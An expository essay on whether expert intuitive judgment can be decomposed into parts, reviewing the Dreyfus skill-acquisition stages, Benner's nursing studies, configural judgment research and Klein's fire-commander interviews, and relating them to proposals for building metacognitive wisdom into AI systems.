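# Expert Intuition and Skill Acquisition: Can Good Judgment Be Broken into Parts?

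## What it means to break a judgment into parts

Expert intuition is a judgment that an experienced person makes quickly, without being aware of the cues that produced it. A cue is an observable feature that gives information about the situation, such as the colour of the smoke at a fire or the tone of a voice on the phone. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment since the 1940s, in chess masters, firefighters, nurses and clinicians. Much of their work is relevant to whether good judgment has parts that people could describe, teach or measure one at a time.

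The question matters in practice to people who want AI systems with good judgment. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI has gained more in intelligence than in wisdom, and they propose working on the missing wisdom one component at a time. Most of their components belong to metacognition, which Steyvers and Peters define in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. One component is intellectual humility, the awareness of what one does and does not know. Another is context adaptability, the ability to notice what makes a situation like or unlike others.

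Johnson and colleagues divide a single medical judgment into four components. In their example, a world-class cardiologist cannot make sense of a patient's symptoms, so she consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She recognises that she does not understand the case (intellectual humility), asks someone who might (perspective seeking), considers whether this patient is unusual enough to make the colleague's knowledge irrelevant (context adaptability) and adopts his view (epistemic deference). They suggest, among other things, training a language model first to recognise when a situation calls for humility and then to act on it. To measure the result, they would give the model dilemmas that psychologists already use with people and have raters score its reflections against fixed criteria.

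By their account, existing tests of metacognition in AI are narrower and have mostly measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated forecaster who says "70% likely" on a hundred occasions is right about seventy times.

The claim that experts do not assemble their judgments from parts can mean several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. A chess master looks at the board and immediately sees a promising move, and a nurse feels that an infant is ill before she can say why. Such cases seem to be an objection to breaking judgments into parts, because if the people with the best judgment do not assemble it that way, a machine could score well on every part and still judge badly. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who described skill as progressing from following rules to acting on intuition, made a related argument against the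 AI programs of their day.

### Intuition, tacit knowledge and holistic judgment

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about professional intuition, but when they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they shared most of them. Klein comes from the naturalistic decision making tradition, whose researchers study experienced people at work to find out which cues they use. Kahneman comes from the heuristics and biases tradition, whose researchers study the errors that people, including professionals, make when they judge by intuition.

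Both traditions treat intuition as a product of what many psychologists call System 1, which is fast, automatic and almost effortless. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and it draws on a limited supply of attention. Kahneman and Klein also assign self-monitoring to System 2. This matters for the AI proposal because humility and calibration are largely about checking a first impression, whereas the objection from experts is largely about where that impression comes from. Someone could therefore accept that the impression has no teachable parts and still think that the checking does.

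Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in performance but cannot fully state. It includes intuition, but also skills that are not judgments, such as typing. A touch typist may type quickly and still struggle to draw the keyboard layout from memory. Most tacit knowledge can be partly stated, though, and the typist can usually place a few of the letters.

A person judging holistically responds to a situation as a whole instead of scoring its features one by one and combining the scores. Holistic judgment is easy to confuse with informal judgment. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish combining information about a person through informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, from combining it through a formal procedure such as an equation.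 A landlord who silently counts a tenant's good and bad points is judging informally but not holistically. Holistic judgment can also be slow, as when a jury deliberates for a week and still convicts on its overall impression of the defendant.

### Four senses of "decomposable"

A judgment can come apart into pieces in at least four ways:

- Decomposable in words: the expert, perhaps with an interviewer's help, can state the cues and rules behind the judgment.
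- Decomposable in process: distinct mental or computational steps produce the judgment, whether or not anyone can report them.
- Decomposable in prediction: a formula over separately scored cues reproduces the judgment or matches its accuracy.
- Decomposable in training: teaching and measuring the components separately results in good overall judgment.

A small child can tell a dog from a cat but cannot say how. Kahneman and Klein use this case to argue that intuition is not magical. They hold that the child relies on valid cues, and that the cues behind any skilled intuition must be specifiable, at least in principle, even if the person using them does not know what they are. The child cannot break the judgment into parts in words, but whether it can be broken down in any other sense remains open. The existence of cues does not show that the process has separate steps, because a mind could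 in principle respond to many cues at once without going through steps worth listing separately.

Hearing gives a clearer example of a judgment made in steps that are not put into words. When a twig snaps behind someone, they can turn towards it partly because the brain registers a tiny difference in when the sound reaches each ear. No listener is aware of making that comparison, and most could not guess that it happens.

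A formula can also predict a person's judgments without describing how she makes them. Suppose a woman looking for a home rates forty flats, each out of ten, and a friend then finds that a formula using only rent, floor area and length of commute predicts her next ratings to within half a point. Her judgment is decomposable in prediction, even though she may have reached each rating by picturing herself at the kitchen table, without doing any arithmetic.

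Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wanted to describe how clinicians turn information about a patient into a diagnosis, and he considered three meanings of "mental process". The first was private experience, which he thought nobody could observe. The second was a physical event in the brain, which the instruments of 1960 could not yet describe usefully. He chose the third, a mathematical relationship between the information a clinician receives and the judgment the clinician makes. On that definition, a model that predicts the clinician's judgments well enough is a complete description of the process. This is a coherent basis for research, but we learn very little from such a model about process in the everyday sense. Later arguments about statistical models of judges have often confused the two senses.

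Johnson and colleagues worry about the same gap in machines. Standard training rewards a model for its outputs, not for the reasoning behind them. They point out that a model trained this way might often copy a wise person's decisions without being wise, so they want tests that examine its reasoning as well as its answers.

We may also be able to watch the steps in a judgment but have no formula that predicts it. Anyone can watch a mechanic listen to an engine, rev it, and then put a hand on the casing, but no formula will predict her diagnosis until someone finds a way to score the sound and the vibration. For this reason, Hoffman had to present every patient to his clinicians as the same set of variables, expressed in numbers or categories. He accepted that this left out interview impressions that might well matter.

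The AI proposals depend most on the training sense, and the other three senses are a poor guide to it. A physics teacher can explain that a cyclist stays upright by steering into the fall, but a child who has memorised the explanation will still topple over. Many adults, on the other hand, learned to read through drills on single letters and sounds, and they now recognise common words without sounding them out. Practising parts can therefore build a skill that no longer uses them, so even if a mature expert shows no trace of separate components, that is weak evidence against teaching beginners by components.

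The AI proposal looks more modest once these senses are separated, because Johnson and colleagues do not claim that wisdom can be broken into parts in words. They expect that writing out all of a wise person's rules of thumb would probably fail, for the same reasons that AI programs built from hand-written expert rules failed. They would rather have machines learn those rules from experience and from others. They are betting that a smaller set of skills, the ones that decide which rule of thumb to use, can be broken into parts in process and in training.

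### When adding up points fails

A judgment can have parts without being the sum of their scores. This undermines a common argument for holistic judgment, which is that expert judgments can't have parts because experts plainly do something subtler than scoring parts and adding them up. An invented example shows the error.

A hypothetical illness has two yes/no symptoms, a rash and a fever. Either symptom alone means a low risk of having the illness, and both mean a high risk. The illness is also somewhat more common in older people. The table shows how many patients in every hundred have it.

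| Symptoms | Under 60 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 10 |
| Rash only | 3 | 12 |
| Fever only | 3 | 12 |
| Both | 60 | 69 |

If a doctor saw only younger patients, a simple points system would correctly rank those with neither symptom, one symptom or both, though it would badly understate the danger of having both. Adding age makes the ranking go wrong. Suppose the doctor assigns points for each cue based on its effect alone, giving 2 for the rash, 2 for the fever and 9 for being over 60. An older patient with neither symptom scores 9 and is seen before a younger patient with both, who scores 4, although the older patient's risk is 10 in 100 and the younger patient's is 60 in 100.

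The fever has to be worth more points than age for the younger patient with both symptoms to rank above an older patient with only a rash. But age has to be worth more points than the fever for an older patient with no symptoms to rank above a younger one with only a fever. No set of points can produce both rankings, even though both are correct.

The table can be reproduced exactly by adding a rule for the combination of rash and fever. The formula starts at 1, adds 2 for a rash, 2 for a fever and 9 for age, and adds a further 55 if the rash and the fever occur together. The judgment therefore has parts in the ordinary sense: three cues and one rule about how two of them combine. A doctor who had learned the pattern from experience might report only that some patients "look wrong", and a researcher who tried only simple addition might conclude that her judgment was holistic. But the failure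 of simple addition does not by itself prove that a judgment has no parts.

Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, calls a rule linear when the overall judgment is a weighted average of the cues, and configural when the weight of one cue depends on the level of the others. He looked for configural judgment in data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from clinicians in the 1950s. Thirteen staff psychologists and sixteen trainees had each read the same 861 personality-test profiles of psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

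Ganzach fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings. The equation was the usual weighted sum plus a term for scatter, the spread of a patient's scores around that patient's own average. Two patients can have the same average when one has two moderate scores and the other has one alarming score and one mild one. A clinician who averages the scores will rate them alike, while one who gives extra weight to the alarming score will rate the second patient as sicker. Nearly all the clinicians gave extra weight to alarming scores, and the experienced ones did so more strongly, with an average scatter coefficient of 0.162 against 0.105 for the trainees.

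Experts departed from simple addition more than novices did, and adding one term to an equation was enough to detect this. The departure was small, since scatter accounted for only about one per cent of the variation in a typical clinician's ratings. It also brought no visible gain in accuracy. The ratings correlated with the hospital diagnosis at 0.285 for the experts and 0.281 for the trainees. Ganzach warns against reading too much into this similarity, because the test scores were only weakly related to the diagnosis, and almost any sensible strategy does about equally well when that is so. Another possible explanation for the departure, which he thinks less likely, is that clinicians give more weight to increases near the top of each scale and do not combine the scales in any special way.

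This defense of decomposition has a limit. Hoffman allowed for models in which the meaning of one piece of information depends on a second, and on a third, and he noticed that the judgment depends less on any single piece as these dependencies multiply. Eleven yes/no cues form 55 pairs and 2,048 possible combinations. A formula with a separate entry for each combination would fit any consistent judge perfectly, but it would be a list of whole cases, which is hardly a breakdown into parts. No sharp line separates the one extra rule in the invented illness from the list of 2,048 cases, so "holistic" is probably best treated as a matter of degree.

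The invented illness also shows a problem with training components separately. Suppose a trainee studies the rash alone, then the fever alone, and passes a test on each. He has correctly learned that either symptom raises a younger patient's risk from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. He would put the risk for a younger patient with both at about 5 in 100, but it is actually 60 in 100. This judgment is fully decomposable in prediction, yet separate lessons on its components leave out the most important rule, which is how the symptoms combine. If humility and context adaptability interact in the same way, a model could pass a test of each but fail when a decision needs both.

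## The five stages from following rules to acting on intuition

The best-known account of how judgment stops being visibly made up of parts comes from the brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart worked in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and decisions, and Hubert was a philosopher. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) argued that beginners follow abstract rules and become skilled by relying less on rules and more on concrete experience. The research office of the US Air Force paid for the work. A companion paper used the model to criticise a proposal for training aircrews to make decisions in emergencies.

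The brothers gathered descriptions of how a task looks to people as they get better at it, and arranged them in a sequence. They ran no experiment of their own. For chess, they drew on Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who had studied how beginners and experienced players perceive the board. For flying, they interviewed pilots and read instruction manuals. The foreign-language stages are closer to an analogy than to data, because the brothers adapted them from David Sudnow's account of learning to improvise jazz. They chose languages because more readers would have learned one.

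They defended this method by arguing that laboratories remove the familiar surroundings on which skill depends. Their example was research by Konečni and Ebbesen on judges who set bail and pass sentence. In the laboratory the judges followed published guidelines, but in court they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. This difference is a good reason to be careful with laboratory results, but it is weaker evidence that experienced judges leave rules behind, because following a probation officer's recommendation is itself a simple rule.

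### A pilot's progress

A novice pilot starts with features that anyone could recognise without having flown, such as an instrument reading or the tilt of the horizon. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call these features context-free. She also learns rules for moving the controls in response to them. She improves by watching her own behaviour, or having an instructor watch it, and bringing it closer to the rules.

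After many hours of flying, she begins to notice recurring patterns. She can tell that she is too high on the approach, that the aircraft is close to a stall, or that her crab angle (the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going) is dangerous. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call such patterns aspects. Her instructor can now give her guidelines that mention aspects, and she becomes what the 1980 report calls competent. But she still treats every aspect as equally important.

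A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in terms of her goal. If she intends to land, her height and crab angle stand out and she ignores the terrain beyond the far end of the runway. If she drifts too far off course, she may consider abandoning the landing and going round again, and then that terrain becomes crucial. She still applies a memorised principle to decide how to move the controls.

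An expert pilot has met so many situations that each one normally brings the right action to mind without her having to apply a principle. Pilots at this stage report that they no longer feel they are flying an airplane, only that they are flying. If they suddenly reflect on what they are doing, they fly worse. The last stage, mastery, consists of moments of absorption in which the expert stops monitoring herself and puts that energy into flying, but it adds no new mental capacity.

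Dreyfus and Dreyfus explain the sequence with four mental functions, each of which has a primitive and a sophisticated form. At each step, one function changes from its primitive form to its sophisticated one.

| Function | Novice | Competent | Proficient | Expert | Master |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Non-situational | Situational | Situational | Situational | Situational |
| Recognition | Decomposed | Decomposed | Holistic | Holistic | Holistic |
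| Decision | Analytical | Analytical | Analytical | Intuitive | Intuitive |
| Awareness | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Absorbed |

A learner's recollection becomes situational when she can recognise a pattern by its similarity to past experience, and her recognition becomes holistic when she sees that similarity between whole situations.

Four functions with two forms each could combine in sixteen ways, but the model allows only five, because each function can change only after those above it in the table have changed. This is a much stronger claim than saying that practice makes people faster and more fluent. A pilot who immediately knew what to do but still saw her situation as a set of separate parts would be a counterexample. Dreyfus and Dreyfus offer no data on whether such pilots exist.

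### Why aspects need examples

An instructor can teach a context-free feature by defining it, for instance by telling the student which dial shows airspeed. Dreyfus and Dreyfus's central claim about teaching is that nobody can teach an aspect by listing the features that tend to occur with it. They say the instructor has to point out clear examples until the student can recognise new ones.

*Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021), by the philosopher B. Scot Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus, restates the model and gives an everyday example from cooking. A cook can tell a learner to turn down the heat and add the garlic quickly if the olive oil smells as though it is starting to burn. The learner can follow this advice only if she knows the smell, which she can't learn from a definition.

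Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that when a person learns from an example, the brain stores the state it was in at the time, in a form that lets the person recognise similar cases later. They concede that no argument in principle rules out the brain storing abstract rules that operate on context-free features instead, but they say there is "not a shred of experimental evidence" for such rules.

That concession leaves open the possibility that a learner extracts a rule from examples without knowing it, just as people can locate a snapped twig without knowing how. The process behind her judgment could then be broken into parts, even though she could not put them into words. The complaint about missing evidence also applies to the brothers' own proposal, because they describe no experiment showing that people store whole situations.

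"Context-free" is a relative term, too. Rousse and Dreyfus point out that a driving instructor does not give students a rule for working out that a mirror shows what is behind them, or for telling trucks from motorcycles. Students can already do these things when they arrive at the first lesson. The simple elements a novice starts from are therefore often things she learned to recognise from examples elsewhere in her life.

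### The envelopes and the cards

Although Dreyfus and Dreyfus distrusted laboratories, they thought two sets of laboratory results supported them. One came from Shiffrin and Schneider, who used simple detection and search tasks. People at first worked slowly and had to pay attention, but after practicing the same sequence of operations they performed it automatically. This matches what pilots say about practice. But Shiffrin and Schneider describe automatic processing as a learned sequence, so a person may still go through every step after they stop attending to it.

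The other, more striking result came from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, D, 4 and 7. The task is to say which cards a person must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

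In a 1972 version, 24 people imagined they were postal workers checking a different rule, "If a letter is sealed, it has a fivepenny stamp on it." They saw the backs of two envelopes, one sealed and one unsealed, and the fronts of two others, one with a fivepenny stamp and one with a fourpenny stamp. The logic is the same, and the right choices are the sealed envelope and the one with the fourpenny stamp. Twenty-two of the 24 got it right, but only seven of the same 24 solved a version with arbitrary symbols.

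Dreyfus and Dreyfus took the gap as a sign that people depend on everyday familiarity whenever they think well. They acknowledged that psychologists disagreed about whether the concrete objects or the realistic relation between them had helped. Griggs and Cox reported in 1982 that the envelopes did not help American students, who had no experience of such a postal rule, although most students solved a version about the legal drinking age. That suggests that familiarity matters more than concreteness, which fits Dreyfus and Dreyfus's view. But Cheng and Holyoak found in 1985 that people with no experience of the postal rule also did well once they had read a reason for it. They concluded that people reason with abstract schemas about permission, and that realistic stories prompt them to use these schemas. On their explanation, the envelope result is evidence for stored abstract rules, for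 which Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw no evidence.

The experiment compares two versions of a puzzle, and nobody in it acquires a skill. So whatever explains the result, it shows little about what changes as a pilot goes from her first lesson to her thousandth landing.

### How the list changed

In their 1986 book, *Mind over Machine*, the brothers revised the stages to novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. The 1980 report had called learners competent once they began to recognise aspects, but the book called them advanced beginners. It redefined competence as choosing a plan and dropped mastery.

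The new stage, competence, adds a step the model had left out. An advanced beginner notices more and more features and aspects but has no sense of which ones matter, so the task can seem to get harder as she learns. A competent performer copes by choosing a goal, which makes some elements relevant and lets her ignore the rest.

Rousse and Dreyfus illustrate the last three stages with a driver leaving a freeway on a curved ramp. The competent driver considers her speed, the road surface and the distance to other cars, and concludes that she should slow down. She then decides whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. The proficient driver feels at once that she is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do. The expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without comparing alternatives.

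In Rousse and Dreyfus's account, emotion drives the change from competence to proficiency. Once a learner chooses her own plan, she can no longer blame the rules when things go badly, and she begins to feel elation and remorse about results. These feelings make successful ways of seeing a situation more likely to occur to her again. Rousse and Dreyfus hold that proficiency seems to develop if, and only if, people take in experience in this involved way. Involvement plausibly helps, but "only if" is a strong claim, and they describe no comparison between involved and detached learners.

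Rousse and Dreyfus also bring mastery back as a sixth stage, but redefine it. Mastery meant absorption in 1980, but by 2021 absorption, or "flow", had become a passing state that any expert may enjoy, and a master was someone dissatisfied with what normally works. She holds back from the action her intuition suggests and deliberately tries another way of seeing the situation. Her performance may get worse for a while, so she mostly does this in practice sessions. Rousse and Dreyfus give the example of Dick Fosbury, who realised that the deep foam mats newly in use at high-jump events made it safe to land on his back. He won the Olympic gold medal in 1968 with his new technique, which changed the sport.

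This revision weakens the idea that people rely steadily less on deliberate choice as they become more skilled. The highest stage now includes choosing a perspective and then an action to go with it, as competent learners do.

### When experts stop to think

The brothers thought that experts still deliberate at times. They wrote that "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works", but only about times when things are proceeding normally. For other times, *Mind over Machine* has a section on what they called deliberative rationality, in which an expert reflects because she is unsure what to do in a situation that resembles ones she has known. A chess master, for instance, may work through a series of moves in her head and then judge the resulting position intuitively.

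In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) cited that section to dispute the psychologist Fernand Gobet's claim that the Dreyfus brothers denied that experts search or think analytically. Gobet (2018) stood by his description in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*. Chess research can help settle how much experts search.

Rousse and Dreyfus now prefer the name "perspectival deliberation". The expert already has an intuitive sense of the situation and tries to improve it. She may have two competing intuitions and imagine where each would lead, or she may feel uneasy without knowing why and turn her attention to details that had seemed unimportant. Rousse and Dreyfus distinguish this from what experts do when no intuition comes. For example, a musician who has played only in small clubs may need a beginner's sort of rule on her first night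 in a large venue, such as turning down the amplifier when she hears feedback.

Their most dramatic example is the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana. Wagner Dodge was leading his crew of parachute firefighters uphill through tall grass with the fire gaining on them. He suddenly set fire to the grass around them and ordered everyone to lie down where it had burned. The others thought he had gone mad. Dodge survived in the ashes, but thirteen of the crew died. Rousse and Dreyfus propose that he had vaguely registered that the grass might be important, and that when he focused on it, he saw that it offered a way to escape.

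This is a reconstruction from published histories, and the same facts fit other theories. Rousse and Dreyfus partly credit Dodge's background knowledge of how fires behave. Someone who thinks experts reason quickly from general knowledge could say Dodge worked out that a fire cannot cross ground with nothing left to burn.

Deliberative rationality allows for much of the checking that Johnson and colleagues want to build into AI systems. An expert who weighs her confidence in an intuition, or asks someone with more experience, shows something close to what Johnson and colleagues call intellectual humility and perspective seeking. But the model gives less reason to hope that anyone could learn these habits separately, because in Rousse and Dreyfus's examples the reflection begins from an intuition or a feeling of unease, and both come from long experience in the same field.

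### Benner's nurses

Most of the direct evidence for the stages comes from nursing. Patricia Benner applied them to nurses in a 1984 book, *From Novice to Expert*, and in later studies with colleagues. They used group interviews, detailed observation and long interviews about nurses' personal histories. Rousse and Dreyfus cite one expert nurse who could tell from a patient's colour, eyes and any trembling that his heart was about to stop, before the monitors registered a change. Benner and her colleagues also write that anxiety gets in the way of beginners' work, while experienced nurses can treat their feelings as a source of information.

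The studies describe something many nurses recognise, but they are weak evidence for stages. In *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing*, Gobet and Chassy examined how Benner's group decided which stage a nurse had reached. Even in the most extensive study, from 1996, the criteria were years of experience and supervisors' opinions, and neither is a reliable guide to skill. If nurses are sorted by seniority and the senior ones talk about whole situations, this shows that nurses' descriptions change with seniority, but not that they change in five steps or that senior nurses judge better.

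Gobet and Chassy also noted that researchers had tested the perception, memory and decisions of novice and expert physicians, but those who studied nurses' expertise had used only qualitative methods. Some of the competencies Benner lists, such as giving the rationale for a procedure, clearly depend on knowledge that nurses can state.

### Are there really stages?

Any gradual improvement can be divided into five named stages. To show that the stages are real, a researcher would need to measure the same learners many times and find abrupt changes between levels. Developmental psychologists have found this difficult even with plentiful data and special mathematics for sudden transitions, and Gobet and Chassy point out that nobody has such data for nurses. The model spread despite the lack of evidence, and Peña (2010), in *The Dreyfus model of clinical problem-solving skills acquisition*, complained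 that physicians were accepting it almost without debate.

The stages are also hard to apply to someone whose skill is uneven. As Benner often noted, a person can be fluent in one part of a field and hesitant in another. A nurse might assess a heart patient at a glance but have to think hard about a burn. If the stages describe people, it is unclear which stage she is in. They could instead describe single performances, so that she is an expert with the heart patient and at an earlier stage with the burn. But then, as Gobet and Chassy argue, the model explains much less, and it makes little sense to ask how long a nurse takes to reach a stage.

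Rousse and Dreyfus choose the second reading. They say that a learner's stage is not rigidly fixed and that an expert may move among all five stages during one performance, depending on how novel the situation is. This answers the objection about uneven skill, but it has the drawback that Gobet and Chassy point out. The model's one remaining firm prediction is that a novice cannot jump straight to competence.

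Physics is a harder case for the model. Gobet and Chassy's *Expertise and Intuition* cites research in which physics experts solved problems at a deep, abstract level while novices worked at a superficial, concrete one. A novice might see a problem about a block on a ramp where an expert sees one about conservation of energy. These findings are the reverse of what Dreyfus and Dreyfus predicted, and neither the 2018 commentary nor the 2021 restatement answers them.

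Part of the model could still be right. The same research found that physicists solve routine problems within seconds, so they may perceive the abstract principle as directly as a pilot perceives that she is too high. If so, they have stopped working through rules, as the brothers said, but their thinking has not become more concrete. This suggests that giving up rules and thinking more concretely are separate changes, though Dreyfus and Dreyfus treated them as one.

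Gobet and Chassy also reject the idea that experts recognise situations holistically. They cite studies in which specialised parts of the brain process faces and words in sequence. These studies are evidence against a literal reading of "holistic", in which the brain takes in a situation without separate steps. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a pilot experiences her approach as a whole, or that an instructor could not teach her to recognise it from a list of features.

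Rousse still thinks the model can be defended against its critics. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) call it well grounded and list the objections to it. One comes from psychologists who study deliberate practice, the effortful training of particular aspects of a performance under guided feedback. They think elite skill depends on this kind of effort and is unlike the smooth coping of everyday life. Rousse and Scapini reply that the model already includes such effort, since experts deliberately step back from fluent performance to keep learning. That makes the model more accurate but also harder to refute, because it now fits both fluent experts and effortful ones.

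Recent research in health care has mostly used the stages without testing them. *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training*, a 2025 review, found that the Dreyfus model was the most cited framework in its field but gave no concrete guidance on how closely to supervise a trainee at each stage. *Clinical Nurse Specialists' Journey From Novice to Expert*, a 2026 systematic review, uses Benner's five stages as its theoretical framework.

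The closest thing to a new test is *A novice to expert analysis of skill development in birth doulas* (Gilliland, 2026). Doulas support people through labour but perform no medical tasks. Gilliland interviewed 65 of them in five waves over twenty years and concluded that they develop much as Benner's nurses do, relying increasingly on intuition. But she chose Benner's framework because it fitted her interviews best, so the interviews could hardly have contradicted it. She also coded them alone. Every doula had attended more than 25 births, so her evidence about novices comes mainly from experienced doulas' memories of how they used to think.

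Gilliland also cites a 2009 study in which K. A. Hoffman, Aitken and Duffield gave patient scenarios to novice and expert nurses. The novices collected 49 different cues and the experts 89. We might expect the opposite if experts mainly learned what to ignore, but the experts were also planning ahead, and a nurse who already suspects what is coming has more things to look for. We can't tell from the number of cues whether the nurses weighed them one at a time or saw them as a single pattern. Gilliland's interviews also don't establish whether doulas pass through the stages in a fixed order or loop back through them, a question she leaves to future research.

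## How fire commanders decide without comparing options

Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that experts normally act without comparing alternatives, but they relied mostly on general descriptions of skill. In 1985 Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco took a more direct approach by asking experienced fire officers from Ohio and Indianapolis what else they had considered when making particular decisions. The US Army paid for the research, and the results appeared in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988).

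Most theories of the time held that people make decisions by listing their options, scoring each one on criteria such as cost and risk, and picking the one with the best total. Klein and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this at a fire, where a minute's delay can mean losing a building. They guessed that a commander would narrow the options to two and compare those. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but the commanders usually considered only one option.

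### Finding the decisions

The 26 officers had an average of 23 years' experience, and all had at least 12. They described 32 incidents that were difficult to command: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The officers first recounted each incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went back over each decision, asking what the officer knew at that moment, what he was trying to achieve, what else he had considered and how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong.

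The researchers identified 156 decision points in these accounts. A moment counted as a decision point if at least two actions were possible, even if only one had occurred to the officer. The officers rarely thought they had been making decisions. If an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewer asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested an option.

The researchers then coded how officers had arrived at each action, recording a match when an officer had recognised the situation as a familiar type and so knew what to do. In three cases, the officer had matched the situation to one specific memory. One commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen during a fire, and moved the crowd back. Usually, though, officers had seen so many similar fires that the separate memories had merged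 into what Klein and colleagues call a prototype.

A decision was "deliberated" if the officer consciously weighed one option against another. During the gas leak, for instance, an officer wondered whether to break into an empty house or look for someone with a key. He decided against breaking in because he worried about how the public saw firefighters. A decision was "constructed" if the situation was unfamiliar and the officer had to invent a response.

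| How the officer decided | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to a familiar type | 10 | 114 | 124 |
| Match to one past case | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Deliberated | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Matches therefore made up 127 of the 156 decisions, or 81 per cent. Officers made 78 per cent of the decisions in less than a minute. Even when they deliberated, they compared options they already had in mind and usually chose on the basis of a single consideration, such as safety or time.

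The researchers also looked for decisions made by following a rule of the form "if x, do y" and found none. This result mostly reflects how they defined a rule, so it supports Dreyfus and Dreyfus less than it seems to. They had trouble telling a rule from a match, and they were looking for rules that a complete novice could safely apply. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" does not qualify, because it takes skill to know when a roof is about to collapse. One officer judged this partly by whether the roof felt spongy underfoot, and Klein and colleagues say that people can learn that feeling only by walking on both solid and spongy roofs. An officer who leaves a spongy roof may well be following a rule that takes experience to use.

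### The fire that lasted a week

Twenty-two of the decisions came from one fire that was very unlike the rest. In midwinter, a tank ruptured at a station that pumped oil and gas to the Midwest, and the burning oil sent up flames more than fifty feet high. The site had no water supply and very little foam. Fire companies from six small towns had to work together in a wind chill of minus 40, and none of them had seen anything like it. They took seven days to contain the fire, and they often argued for hours about what to do next.

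Klein and colleagues think the chiefs compared options because this fire didn't match any type they knew. That is plausible, but unfamiliarity was not the only difference between the pumping station and the other incidents. The chiefs also had more time, and they made most of their decisions as a group. People in a group have to discuss options even if each person has only one in mind. Some of the situation was also familiar, since the researchers coded ten of the 22 decisions as matches.

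The text of their report gives roughly 59 per cent as the share of decisions at the pumping station that the chiefs deliberated over, but the table gives 8 out of 22, which is 36 per cent. The table is probably right, because its rows add up correctly and a second table repeats the same counts. Even counting the four constructed decisions as deliberated would raise the share to only 55 per cent.

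The chiefs eventually got outside help. One team of specialists from an oil company climbed the burning tank, boasting of their courage, but had to retreat when their equipment failed. Later, two men from another company looked over the site and immediately knew what equipment they needed and how to use it. Both teams had arrived as experts and seemed sure of themselves.

### The basement fire

The best-known incident in the study began as an ordinary house fire. A captain led his crew inside and found flames in a back room. They sprayed the flames with water, but it had less effect than he expected. The room was also unusually hot and quiet. He did not know what was wrong, but he ordered his men out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, directly beneath them, which explained why the water wasn't working and why the room was so hot yet so quiet.

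The captain attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he was responding to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of water, which went together in the fires he knew but not in this one. They found three decisions in which an officer changed his plan because the situation no longer fit the type he had thought it was.

The danger sign was the combination of great heat and quiet, just as it was the combination of rash and fever in the invented illness. Great heat is normal in a burning house, and quiet is normal in a house with a small fire, but the two do not normally occur together.

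The case is also relevant to the proposal by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues to train AI systems in intellectual humility. The captain realised that he did not understand the fire, and he acted on that before he had an explanation. But he noticed that something was wrong only because he had a detailed idea of how a fire should respond to water. A novice equally willing to admit ignorance would have had no reason to leave.

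We should treat the story with some caution. Klein and colleagues tell it twice, and the versions differ. In one, the whole crew got out and the floor collapsed within a minute. In the other, the captain stayed behind to look for a man his crew thought was missing, and jumped out of a window when the floor gave way. He also names the cues himself in this version: "If you cool something down, it becomes cool and this didn't." The fire happened ten years before the interview, so we can't tell whether he was aware of those cues at the time or worked them out later.

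### Recognise, imagine, act

Klein and colleagues used the interviews to build the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model. Klein gives a fuller version in his chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), a book edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues. As a procedure, it goes like this:

1. The commander takes in the situation. If it is unfamiliar, he looks for more information.
2. If he recognises it, he knows four things: which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what people typically do about it.
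3. If events go against his expectations, he reassesses the situation.
4. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the typical action in this particular place. Klein calls this mental simulation.
5. If the action works in his imagination, he carries it out. If it nearly works, he modifies it. If it fails, he moves on to the next most typical action and imagines that.

Klein describes three variants. In a simple match, the commander recognises the situation and acts at once. In the second, he imagines the action before taking it. The most complex variant uses the whole procedure, including going back to reassess the situation or find another action.

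The commander at one of the apartment fires went through most of these steps. He saw no smoke from the front of the building, but in the basement he found flames climbing the laundry chute. He recognised a vertical fire that had only just started. His goal was to put it out before it spread, and the cue to check was how far up it had gone. He expected his crews to get above it in time, so he took the typical action and sent them to the lower floors with hoses.

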